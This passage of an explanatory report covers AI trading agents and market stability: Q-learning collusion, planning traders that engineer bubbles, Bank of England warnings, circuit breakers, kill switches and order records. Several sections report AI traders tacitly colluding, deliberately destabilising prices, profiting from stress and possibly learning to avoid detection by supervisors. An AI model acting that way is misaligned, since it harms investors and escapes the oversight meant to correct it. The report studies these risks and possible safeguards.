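where V(s) is the value of being in situation s, E is an average over what might happen, and s′ is the next situation. Q-learning approaches a solution by trial and error, without a model of the market. Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a set of discussion slides on the study, notes that it judges the programs' behaviour once their learning has stabilised.

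The programs earned more than traders competing with each other would, "without agreement, communication, or intent". In some settings their profits nearly matched those of a full cartel, according to a Bank of England speech by Jonathan Hall. In the example above, that would be close to $125 each instead of $111.

Two mechanisms produced these profits, depending on the amount of noise. With little noise, the programs learned price-trigger strategies, in which they held back until a price suggested cheating and then traded aggressively. In the example, a price of $10.625 instead of $10.50 would be evidence of cheating if noise usually moved the price by only a cent, but not if noise often moved it by a dollar.

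With a lot of noise, the programs traded too cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program estimates that an order for 375 shares will earn $141 and an order for 250 will earn $125. For simplicity, this example ignores future profits and uses a learning rate of 0.1. The program buys 375 shares just as noise raises the price by an extra dollar, and it loses $234. Its estimate for the large order drops to $103, so it switches to the small one. Because it now seldom experiments, it may never correct this estimate, even though the large order was better.

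Good luck has no such lasting effect, because a program that overrates the large order after a lucky trade keeps using it, and later results correct the estimate. Small orders have bad luck too, but an unlucky dollar lowers their estimate by $25, compared with $37.50 for large orders, so the programs tend to abandon large orders first. In the fund experiment by Anand and colleagues, Q-learning investors gave up on staying in the fund for much the same reason.

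Goldstein (2026), in slides for the European Central Bank's annual forum, labels the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less accurate and reduce liquidity. Prices become less accurate because informed traders place smaller orders, as in the example. Liquidity probably falls because a small order from informed traders can now indicate a large gap between price and value, so the market maker moves the price further for each share.

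### Traders that plan ahead

Ordinary Q-learning programs choose an action by looking up its estimated value. A planning program also predicts how its orders today will change tomorrow's market, so it can deliberately set up a later profit. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a follow-up study of such traders. Goldstein's slides list the same three economists as its authors.

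The market has three main groups: a few informed speculators; positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall; and arbitrageurs, who bet on prices returning to value but face constraints on how much they can trade. Together, the speculators push the price away from value, draw in the feedback investors, and then unwind their positions at a profit. This produces either a bubble or a "negative bubble", in which the price is too low.

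An example shows why the feedback investors are essential. Suppose a share is worth $10, and every 100 shares sold lower its price by one cent. Two speculators borrow 10,000 shares and sell them, which takes the price from $10 to $9, so they receive $9.50 a share on average. The fall makes feedback investors sell, and the price drops further. The speculators then buy back 10,000 shares to return to the lenders, which raises the price by a dollar. The feedback investors start buying again only after that.

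| Feedback strength g | Lowest price | Speculators' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.00 | $0 |
| 0.2 | $8.75 | $2,500 |
| 0.5 | $8.00 | $10,000 |
| 0.8 | $5.00 | $40,000 |

Without feedback investors, the speculators buy back at their average selling price and earn nothing. With g at 0.5, they buy back at $8.50 on average and earn $1 a share. But if arbitrageurs raise the price from $8 to $9 before the speculators start to buy, the profit disappears. The study's results fit this pattern, because its planning traders settled on destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong.

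Dou identifies two obstacles that ordinary collusion faces to a lesser degree. First, once a large bubble has formed, following the plan is no longer in each speculator's interest. At $8, each of the two speculators has 5,000 shares to buy back. Whoever buys first pays $8.25 per share on average and the other pays $8.75, so both want to go first. Second, if a speculator deviates and no large bubble appears, the others have little means of punishing the deviation.

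The programs overcame both obstacles in the simulations. They learned what Dou calls "compounded price-trigger rules" and coordinated without communication or shared intent.

The conditions for this strategy also suggest some remedies. A cap on positions would be especially effective in the example, because a smaller sale moves the price less and the speculators profit on fewer shares. Halving their position would cut their profit to a quarter. Lower feedback strength would also help, as would buyers with enough money to trade against the mispricing.

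### Hall's warnings about deep trading agents

Some officials also worry that AI traders could learn to manipulate prices. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, presents a thought experiment about "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out trading strategies. It includes two agents, nicknamed Val and Flo.

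Val, a trading program, estimates what assets are worth and buys the cheap ones. This makes prices more accurate in normal times, so investors move their money from human traders to programs like Val, but the market becomes brittle. Hall compares the risk to an experiment in which a change to a picture of a panda, too small for people to see, made a neural network confidently identify it as a gibbon. A tiny price change might likewise turn a "buy" signal into a "strong sell", and a supervisor would find it very hard to tell whether the program had made an error or had found something important in the prices.

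As more money follows one strategy, traders also need to borrow more to keep up their returns, which leaves them more exposed to a shock. Hall cites Long-Term Capital Management as a precedent. The hedge fund, whose founders included Nobel laureates, nearly collapsed after Russia's 1998 financial crisis.

Flo is an AI trader that predicts what other traders will do and aims to make a profit. The public wants a stable market, but Flo might learn that it profits most when markets are unstable, and so make any outside shock worse. Its supervisors might see no sign of this tendency on an ordinary day.

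Hall proposed training such programs on regulators' rules, testing them in simulated markets with other agents, and stress-testing them for hidden tendencies to amplify shocks. Hall also said firms should keep tight loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch, and warned in the speech that a program might learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to follow the rules.

In April 2025, the full committee similarly warned that models might learn that "stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely, according to the news report *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. That October, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

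By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The threat to liquidity matters most for flash crashes. Like the 2024 speech, this is a warning about what agents could do, not evidence that they have done it.

### Why messages and code may reveal little

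Investigators often prove collusion between people with e-mails, chat logs or recorded phone calls. The programs in the first Dou study exchanged no messages, so there would be no such evidence. Reading the code would not help much either, because Q-learning code contains little more than the update formula, which is the same whether a program learns to compete or to collude.

The program's learned behaviour is stored in its estimates. If these are in a small table, an engineer can look up what the program does after an unexpectedly high price. A neural network spreads the same information over a huge number of internal settings. Hall points out that one simplified explanation can fit several networks that differ in subtle ways, so an explanation that looks harmless may omit an important difference. Agents that learn alongside one another may also develop signals that people cannot interpret.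 A language-model agent produces text that a supervisor can read, but the text may not include everything that influenced an order.

Testing what a program does is more promising. To look for a price-trigger strategy, a firm could show the program a price that suggests cheating and see whether it trades aggressively for a few rounds before holding back again. This test would miss the learning flaw, because an overcautious program doesn't respond to cheating this way. To detect that flaw, the firm could make the program place larger orders many times and compare their average profit with the program's estimate.

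Human approval of each order would do little to prevent this kind of collusion. In the example, the supervisor would see an order for 250 shares, fewer than a competing trader would buy, and would have no reason to reject it. Caps on order size or position would not stop it either, because collusion makes the orders smaller. Preset limits are much more useful against the planning strategy, which requires a large position.

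### Laws that depend on intent

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans collusion through agreements between competitors, and programs that have never communicated may not have an agreement in the legal sense. Spoofing, under US law, depends on intent. In Sarao's case, regulators could point to a person who used a program designed for spoofing. But a program might learn by trial and error that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them moves prices in its favour, in which case perhaps nobody at the firm intended to mislead anyone.

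The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent. It covers trades and orders that are likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, so a regulator can often act without proving why someone placed them. The regulator still has to distinguish manipulation from a legitimate strategy that happened to move the price.

Hall argues that managers remain responsible for what their algorithms do. On this view, a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one must answer for any problems the added complexity causes. This is a good basis for supervising firms, but it doesn't establish the intent that a fraud case may require. Intent is easier to prove if staff discover that a program profits from disruption and leave it running. That could give firms a reason not to check, unless the law also penalises them for failing to test.

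Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement and no intent to do wrong. This criticism is fair when the profits come from the learning flaw, because those programs are not enforcing anything on one another. It is weaker for price-trigger strategies, in which the threat of retaliation keeps profits high. Other investors get less accurate prices in both cases, whether or not the behavior is legally collusion.

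### From simulated traders to real markets

Dou and colleagues simulated only a few speculators, and real markets usually have many more. Here is the earlier example again, with more traders who know that the share is worth $11:

| Number of traders | Profit each if all hold back | Profit from cheating once | Profit each if all compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $125 | $141 | $111 |
| 5 | $50 | $90 | $28 |
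| 10 | $25 | $76 | $8 |

With two traders, cheating raises the cheater's profit by about an eighth. With ten, cheating triples that profit, and the others would have to compete for four rounds instead of two to make it unprofitable. Collusion is therefore most plausible where only a few firms have the necessary information or speed. Some parts of the market look like this. In the E-mini, for example, Kirilenko and co-authors classed only 16 accounts as High Frequency Traders.

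New competitors can also break up collusion. If two traders hold back and leave the price at $10.50, a third who knows the share's value can buy 250 shares and earn about $62. However, the newcomer needs the same information, which may be expensive, and if it also learns from profit, it might eventually start holding back.

Training time is another obstacle. If a program needed a million rounds to settle on a strategy, training would take almost 4,000 years at one round per trading day, or about 43 trading days at one round a second. Even in 43 days, market conditions and rivals' programs could change several times. Firms can train faster in a simulated market, but a program that has learned to collude with simulated rivals may not manage it with real ones. The collusion would carry over more easily if several firms used copies of the same program.

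No one has documented a case of AI traders teaching themselves to collude or manipulate prices in a real financial market. One possible reason is that few firms have used the necessary technology. Hall's speech cites a survey by the Dutch markets regulator, which found that firms trading their own money used machine learning widely, but mostly in simple forms such as linear regression. The Bank of England (2026) wrote in April that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI.

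The absence of cases is only mildly reassuring, because this behaviour would be hard to find. Regulators do not know what profits firms would have earned if they had competed, and unusually high profits could simply come from better forecasts.

### The link to flash crashes

Higher profits from collusion do not in themselves cause crashes. In the two-trader example, collusion leaves the price 17 cents further from the share's value than competition does. This costs other investors money but does not make the price fall suddenly. The same is true of the overcautious programs, which trade less than they should.

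Collusion could deepen crashes by reducing liquidity, which raises feedback strength. In a fragile market with a feedback strength (g) of 0.8, a 20% increase in price impact would raise g to 0.96, and an initial fall of 2% would grow to 50% instead of 10%. The 20% figure is an assumption. The study also measured liquidity in a market where speculators trade on information about value, not one that market makers are leaving.

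Anand and colleagues note that much of the research on algorithmic collusion covers situations with only one stable outcome. A run on a fund can have two stable outcomes, as can a crash in which market makers must decide whether to keep buying, so this research is little help in understanding either.

A trading program that learns can increase price swings without colluding. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) modelled a market with rational investors and a Q-learning program whose demand depends on how profitable trading has recently been. The program's orders move the price, which changes the returns it learns from and therefore its next orders. The size of this effect depends on the program's share of the market and how fast it learns. Prices became more volatile, but investors were sometimes better off on average because the program took on risks they wanted to pass on.

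Planning traders have the most direct connection to flash crashes. If they push a price below the share's value and it recovers within minutes, this is by definition a flash crash. In the example with g at 0.5, the price falls 20% and then returns to $10. When a bubble bursts, by contrast, the price falls to the share's value and stays there. The simulations show that programs can learn such strategies, but not how quickly the price would fall or how often this would happen in a real market.

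The danger would be greater if many other traders sold automatically as prices fell. DeepSeek agents without safeguards did this in Wang and Saxena's simulation, and a trader that plans ahead could learn to trigger their selling. If brokers used loss limits that halt such agents instead of making them sell, that trader would have less forced selling to exploit and would profit less from starting a crash.

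## Trading halts at exchanges

A circuit breaker stops everyone's orders, so it can interrupt a fall that many traders cause together, whereas a firm's loss limits and kill switch stop only that firm's orders. US exchanges use price bands for single shares and separate halts for the whole stock market.

### Price bands for single shares

LULD keeps a share's trades within a band around a reference price, which is the share's average trade price over the last five minutes. The reference price changes only when that average has moved by at least 1%, and it stays in place for at least 30 seconds. According to the LULD Operating Committee, the band for shares above $3 extends 5% in each direction if the company is in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, another index of large companies, and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. Large companies' bands double for the last 25 minutes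 of the trading day.

Here is how a pause might start for a large company's share:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The reference price is $100, so the band runs from $95 to $105. |
| 10:00:20 | A large sale uses up the offers to buy at $95 and above. The lowest offer to sell is now $95, which starts a "limit state". |
| 10:00:35 | Shares are still on offer at $95 after 15 seconds, so the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. |
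| 10:05:35 | The exchange matches the accumulated orders in an auction. If the price is $97, that becomes the reference price, and the new band runs from $92.15 to $101.85. |

The share can still trade within the band during a limit state, so buyers can end it by buying every share offered at $95, or sellers can end it by cancelling their offers. Only 11.1% of the 97,195 limit states in 2025 led to a pause, so one or the other usually happens. Programs probably did most of the buying and cancelling, since 15 seconds is very little time for a person to notice a fall and decide to buy.

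All US trading venues must apply the same band, so a seller cannot avoid it by going to another exchange. The LULD Plan lets the main exchange extend a pause by five minutes. The exchange may also pause trading at its discretion if the highest bid has dropped below the band while sellers are still asking for prices inside it. No automatic pause follows in that situation, so someone at the exchange has to judge whether the market is still working.

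### Slow slides

The band moves down with the average price, so a share can fall a long way without touching it. Suppose a $100 share drops steadily by $1 a minute and trades at an even pace:

| Minutes | Price | Reference price | Lower edge of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 5 | $95 | $98.01 | $93.11 |
| 10 | $90 | $93.21 | $88.55 |
| 15 | $85 | $87.75 | $83.36 |

The share loses 15% in 15 minutes without entering a limit state. In a long, steady slide, the five-minute average equals the price two and a half minutes earlier, so the price reaches a 5% band only if it falls by roughly 2% a minute or more. If the share fell by $3 a minute, it would reach the band after 100 seconds.

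The false headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation caused no trading pauses for the same reason. The real rule is slightly stricter than their version because its reference price changes in steps and lags further behind the market. Even so, a share could lose almost 7% in four minutes without reaching the edge of the price band.

It may not matter much if the band misses a 15-minute slide, because a pause is meant to give buyers time and they already have it. A slide of three or four minutes is more worrying because it is too slow to trigger the band but still leaves most investors too little time to react.

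### Halts for the whole market

Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close, so a slow decline counts in full. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts apply only until 3:25 p.m.

US regulators introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Before 2020, the halts were triggered on only one day, 27 October 1997, when the thresholds were still set in Dow points. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) recounts that a 350-point fall, or 4.54%, stopped trading for half an hour at 2:36 p.m. After the market reopened, prices fell quickly to the 550-point threshold, and the exchanges closed early, at 3:30. The market steadied the next day. Regulators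 later switched to percentages and made the thresholds considerably wider.

### European interruptions and linked markets

EU law requires each trading venue to be able to halt or restrict trading after a sudden large price move, but lets each venue set its own thresholds. Germany's Xetra market, for example, uses a "dynamic" range around the last trade and a wider "static" range around the last auction price. If the next trade would fall outside either range, continuous trading stops and the exchange holds a short auction. Traders call this a volatility interruption. The auction ends at a random moment, which makes it harder to time an order for the last instant.

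The static range partly protects against slow slides, because it stays in place until the next auction. Xetra also keeps the exact widths of its price ranges secret, so traders can't tell precisely how close an interruption is.

A pause on one venue does not automatically stop trading in the same share elsewhere. When a major venue halts a share, it must notify its regulator, and the authorities can then decide whether other venues should halt it too. In the Citigroup case, European shares reached their low within five minutes, so that decision could easily come too late.

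Similar problems arise between different products, as when CME paused its sterling futures in 2016 while the currency market stayed open. Halting both markets doesn't solve every problem. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models a rule that halts a main market and a smaller linked one together. In the model, traders move from the main market to the smaller one, which makes prices in the main market less variable but also reduces its liquidity.

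### 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy set off heavy selling before US share trading began. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the main findings of the SEC staff's study of that morning. The E-mini reached its 5% limit and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and was above its opening price by 9:40. Shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below Friday's close in the first 15 minutes of trading.

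The exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. That is about 30 times the daily average in 2025. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) had most of the trouble. An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because market makers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. This is risky when trading in either the fund or the shares may stop. The New York Stock Exchange opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, as the SEC's chair said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

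The late openings were not the only cause of the discounts. Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100, which includes no New York-listed shares, had as large a discount as the iShares S&P 500 fund.

Three funds that track the S&P 500 can be compared because they own the same shares. SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) reports that the gap between buying and selling prices was about six times its usual width for SPY and for a Vanguard fund. The iShares fund was paused twice, and between the pauses its gap grew to more than 250 times its average. Its price also strayed far from the futures price, while the other two stayed fairly close. The pauses may have driven market makers away, but a fund is also more likely to reach its price band and trigger a pause if its market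 makers have already left.

Of the 462 ETFs in that analysis, 90 had at least one pause, and one of those had 11. Repeated pauses can delay a price recovery. If a fund worth $40 reopens at $30 with a 10% band, buyers can't pay more than $33 until the band moves, and trying to may trigger another pause. Nadig reports that 60% of the day's pauses came while prices were rising from their lows.

The market-wide halt never started because the official S&P 500 fell only 5.2%. Its calculation used Friday's closing prices for New York shares that had not yet started trading. At current prices, SPY's holdings had lost 8%, enough to trigger a 15-minute halt.

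Exchanges then changed how they set the first reference price for a share with no opening trade. It had been the midpoint between the offers to buy and sell, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses*. If a share had closed at $98 and the opening offers were $60 and $100, the midpoint was $80, so an ordinary trade near $98 was outside the band. Exchanges replaced the midpoint with the previous close, and Hughes found that this change sharply reduced the number of pauses. A later amendment made reopenings more uniform, and a commentator in Markets Media expected it to reduce repeated pauses.

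### China in January 2016

China introduced market-wide halts at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, it took only seven minutes to reach the 7% limit. It hit both limits again on 7 January, when the whole session, including the halt, lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

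The small distance between the two thresholds was probably a large part of the problem. Once the market reopened at 5% down, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a reason to sell at once. In the United States, the index has to fall another six points after the first halt to trigger the second, and the second halt also lasts only 15 minutes. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also judge the Chinese halts a failure.

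The threshold was also tight for such a volatile market. Chen, a co-author of the circuit-breaker study, told Vereckey that volatile markets need wider thresholds than calmer ones. For Chinese shares, Huxiu's analysis of the July 2026 falls suggests trying a cooling-off auction after an intermediate fall, so that people could still trade while the market calmed down.

### The United States in March 2020

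At the start of the Covid pandemic, the 7% halt stopped US share trading four times in ten days. The S&P 500 never fell by 13%, the threshold for a second halt, so there was no rapid second halt like China's. But on three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which the halt had begun. Investors had good reasons to think that companies were worth less, and a 15-minute halt could not change those reasons.

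Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges studied trades and offers around the four halts. On average, selling pressure eased afterwards, returns steadied and prices became more informative. Just before the halts, traders held back from aggressive trading rather than rushing to sell. However, the federation represents the exchanges that run these halts, and four halts in one crisis are a small sample. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts, but Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine, because the researchers saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the threshold.

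### The case for halts and the rush to sell

A halt gives brokers time to contact clients, get new instructions and collect more cash from clients who have borrowed, according to *Critical Market Crashes*. It also lets potential buyers check for bad news. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a share price spiral to a bank run, because people sell when they expect others to sell. A halt can interrupt the run before everyone acts on that expectation. But Bongaerts and colleagues call circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied", and *Critical Market Crashes* notes that some countries with strict halts, including France and Switzerland, had some of the largest losses in 1987.

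The main objection is that traders may rush to sell before a halt locks them in. Subrahmanyam showed in theory that this can make prices more variable. Chen, Petukhov and Wang worked out the effect in a model with two groups of investors. The optimists, whose beliefs are correct, start with 90% of the wealth and borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average weighted by each group's share of total wealth:

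1 / price = w₁ / V₁ + w₂ / V₂

V₁ is what the share's price would be if only optimists traded, V₂ is what it would be if only pessimists did, and w₁ and w₂ are each group's fraction of the wealth. If V₁ is $100, V₂ is $98 and the optimists have 90% of the wealth, the price is $99.80.

In the model, a 5% fall closes the market for the rest of the day. An optimist with an outstanding loan could not sell if the news then got worse, and might be unable to repay. So the optimists sell their extra shares before trading stops, and the price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to hold shares. The price is therefore $98 when trading stops, however little of the wealth the pessimists have. Investors anticipate this, which lowers the price even before it reaches the threshold.

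| Near the threshold | Volatility without a circuit breaker | Volatility with one |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through the day | About 3.2% | 6% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 3% | 4.5% |

Higher volatility makes a halt more likely, which traders call the magnet effect. The circuit breaker makes daily price ranges above 6.5% less common but ranges between 4.5% and 6.5% more common.

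Chen and colleagues deliberately left out false news, faulty programs and market makers who withdraw, to isolate the drawbacks of a halt. A halt can therefore solve few problems in the model. Closing the market for the rest of the day is also a much greater burden than a 15-minute pause.

The final version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) tests its model's predictions on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the price approached a circuit-breaker threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading grew heavier and further falls became more likely. This matches the model, but the market is usually close to a 7% fall because something terrible has happened, and that alone could explain much of the pattern. The paper concludes that circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off overall, doing more harm when people trade mainly to share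 risk and more good when they trade on irrational beliefs.

The design of the trigger may weaken the rush to trade before a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) finds that a trigger based on volatility instead of price has a weaker magnet effect. Secret thresholds like Xetra's might help for a similar reason, because traders don't know exactly when a halt will come.

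### Number, depth and bad prices

Price bands are best at preventing trades at absurd prices, such as the one-cent trades of 2010. But a price can still fall in stages, and the day's first reference price may itself be low. In August 2015, six of the 41 largest companies dropped more than 20% below the previous Friday's close soon after opening, and trading paused in only one of them. At the time, bands were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of trading, but that rule no longer applies.

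The evidence on whether halts make crashes shallower is mixed. CME's five-second pause in 2010 is the best example of a halt that ended a fall, though the timing could be partly a coincidence. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, LULD made the 2010-sized crash shallower. But prices in China fell again within minutes after the first halt, and prices in South Korea did not recover on the day of its 20-minute halt in June 2026. Halts seem to help most when the selling is temporary and closely linked markets stop together.

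There is little reason to think that halts make crashes much rarer, because a halt begins only after a price has fallen. Halts might discourage someone from starting a crash on purpose. In the earlier example of planning traders, a 5% band would interrupt the fall from $10 to $8 at $9.50, leaving less profit. A rush to sell could have the opposite effect by turning a moderate fall into a crash. No study has measured the net result. A researcher who counts only falls of more than 5% could find fewer crashes simply because bands stop some falls at 5%.

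### Pauses and AI traders

CME's five-second pause was long enough for fast programs but would be too short for a language-model agent that needs four minutes to make a decision. LULD's five-minute pause allows about one such decision. Slower agents may not finish in time, and an agent that was already reasoning when the pause began may produce an order based on outdated prices and news.

A model given enough time may still make the same decision. DeepSeek sold every time Wang and Saxena showed it the false report of an investigation, so it would probably sell again after a pause unless its prompt had changed. A denial from the company, for example, could change the decision. After the Emulex hoax, Nasdaq kept trading stopped until the hoax was public, which probably did more good than a fixed five-minute halt would have. The tariff story of 2025 took up to half an hour to clear up. For false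 news, it may be better for a person to decide when trading resumes.

A trading halt is less effective against a faulty program if the fault remains when trading resumes. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which a halt prevented large price changes partly because the period of erroneous orders ended during the halt. Knight Capital's staff failed to find the fault in their program in 45 minutes, so the program would have resumed sending the same kind of orders after several five-minute pauses.

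A pause could also remove the differences in timing that protect a market from similar agents. Suppose 400 agents each want to sell 300 shares. Their orders would normally arrive over several minutes, but after a pause all 120,000 shares could go into one auction. The price would then depend on how many buyers the pause attracted. In Wang and Saxena's market, buyers take 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below value. The price would be $5 below value if the auction collected five minutes of this buying, and $25 below if it collected only one minute.

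Brokers could reduce this risk by cancelling an agent's pending orders when a pause begins and requiring the agent to decide again afterwards, with the reason for the pause included in its prompt. They could also let agents resume at different times. Nobody has tested either measure.

Learning programs may adapt to trading halts. A program that has lost money while stuck in a pause could learn to sell as the price nears the edge of the band. Unlike most people, it could do this within the few seconds before a limit state. If many programs learned to do this, the magnet effect could become stronger in single shares, where prices often fall too quickly for people to rush to sell before a halt.

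### Trading through the night

Major US exchanges scheduled overnight trading to begin at 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026, bringing trading to 23 hours a day from Sunday night to Friday. The night session ends at 4 a.m. and has its own rules, set out in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Most shares have a price band based on two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The band runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. A share that closes at $100 and last trades at $104 has a band of $80 to $124.80.

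The band does not move during the night, so a gradual fall in the share price cannot lower it. But trading does not pause automatically when the price reaches the edge of the band. The exchange may halt the share if, for instance, traders keep placing orders outside the band. The share then stays halted until the night session ends, when the SEC expects more buyers and sellers to be available. Neither the daytime nor the overnight bands apply from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. or from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. The exchanges left the early morning without bands so that prices could respond to company news.

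Overnight trading through brokers and banks made up 0.8% of total volume in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). A small group of similar agents could disrupt such a thin market. If the order book were ten times thinner than in Wang and Saxena's simulation, 20 agents might do as much damage as 200 did there.

Agents can trade at 3 a.m. while the people responsible for them sleep. A customer who must approve each order will probably miss the request, which at least delays the sale. If the agent can act without approval, it may be morning before anyone checks what it did. Denials of false reports could also take longer at night. Until the exchanges know more about overnight trading, brokers would have good reason to set lower limits for agents during these hours.

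### A stop aimed at faulty AI

The Bank of England is considering whether markets need a control to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The control's usefulness would depend on what triggers it and whose orders it stops.

A price trigger would be fast, but it would react the same way to a faulty model, a human panic and real bad news. It would add little to the existing halts unless it acted earlier or stopped only some traders. After August 2015, NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* discussed a market-wide halt triggered by the number of securities already paused. This would detect trouble as it spread but would not identify its cause.

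| Possible trigger | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A steep fall in price | Any sudden selling | Also stops justified falls |
| Many paused securities | Trouble spreading between shares | Reacts late |
| The same order from many agents | Agents reacting alike | Could be a correct response to real news |
| A report that a model is faulty | A known fault | Someone has to find the fault first |

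To detect agents that react alike, an exchange would need to know which model was behind each order, and to know it quickly enough to act. A report of a fault in one model would justify a narrower halt, which could block that model's orders while other trading continued. This would work well if a vendor discovered that an update had made its agents misread prices, but it would be too slow for a fault that emptied the order book in a minute.

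Stopping all AI traders could deepen a crash, because some of them are market makers. Suppose feedback strength (g) is 0.5 and the stop halves the selling that each 1% fall sets off. If the stop also removes two thirds of the offers to buy, each share sold moves the price three times as far, and g rises to 0.75. An initial fall of 2% would then grow to 8%, compared with 4% without the stop.

A stop that blocked only AI traders' sales and left their offers to buy in place would reduce g to 0.25, and the total fall would be about 2.7%. But a market-making program that cannot resell what it buys has little reason to keep buying. Investors who relied on agents would also be stuck with falling shares while others could sell, so they would try to sell before the stop began.

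The definition of an AI trader would also matter. If human approval exempted an order, customers could avoid the stop by approving orders they had not read. Blocking new orders would also not affect any stop-loss orders that an agent had already placed at the exchange. A rule could cover both cases by requiring brokers to mark every order that came from an agent and cancel it on request.

Halting only a faulty model's trading would be most likely to work if market makers did not depend on the same model. Wang and Saxena's automatic freeze worked under a similar condition. Before using such a halt in a real market, officials would need to know how many of the waiting buy orders it would remove.

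## How supervisors monitor AI trading

Officials could halt one faulty AI model without stopping other traders only if they knew which orders came from it. Standard order records in the United States and the European Union identify firms, accounts and sometimes algorithms, but not the AI model behind an order. Regulators also usually receive these records long after a flash crash has ended.

### What the order records contain

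The main US record is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that the SEC ordered after the 2010 crash. It records each order for listed shares and options from when a broker receives it until it trades or is cancelled, and links the order to a customer account. Brokers and exchanges report each day's orders by the next morning. They then correct errors, so regulators normally wait until the fifth trading day for the corrected data.

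The audit trail may shrink. In a February letter to the SEC's chair, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) listed more limited surveillance and improvements to existing systems as options. In 2025, the SEC had already exempted brokers from reporting certain personal information about customers.

The audit trail does not cover futures, so an order like Waddell & Reed's in 2010 would appear only in the futures exchange's own records. CME requires traders to mark each order as manual or automated, but a simple fixed-rule algorithm and a language-model agent get the same mark.

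EU records come closer to identifying who or what made a decision. Investment firms report each completed trade with one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm that executed the trade. Exchanges keep the same codes for every order, including orders that never result in a trade.

| Record | What it identifies | When regulators get it |
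|---|---|---|
| US audit trail | The broker, the customer account and each step of the order | First reports the next morning, corrected data within five trading days |
| EU trade reports | The person or algorithm behind each completed trade | By the end of the next working day |
| EU exchanges' order records | The person or algorithm behind each order | On request |

Each European firm chooses its own codes for the algorithms in its trading records, so supervisors cannot tell from the codes whether programs at two firms use the same language model. If that model misread an announcement and agents at both firms sold the same share, the records might show that algorithm A17 at one firm and algorithm X204 at the other sold in the same second, but not that both used the same model.

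Some AI decisions may not be reported under an algorithm's code. When a person and an algorithm both help execute a trade, the firm decides which was mainly responsible and reports only that one. A retail customer's own AI agent would probably be missing too, because the codes cover only decisions made within the investment firm.

Regulators can ask firms which models they use, but the firms may know little about them. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to 凤凰网. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

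Britain has a regime that would let regulators oversee critical suppliers directly. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the Treasury had not committed to bringing major AI and cloud companies into this regime by the end of the year. A minister said the first decisions on which suppliers to include would come in 2026.

### Before a crash

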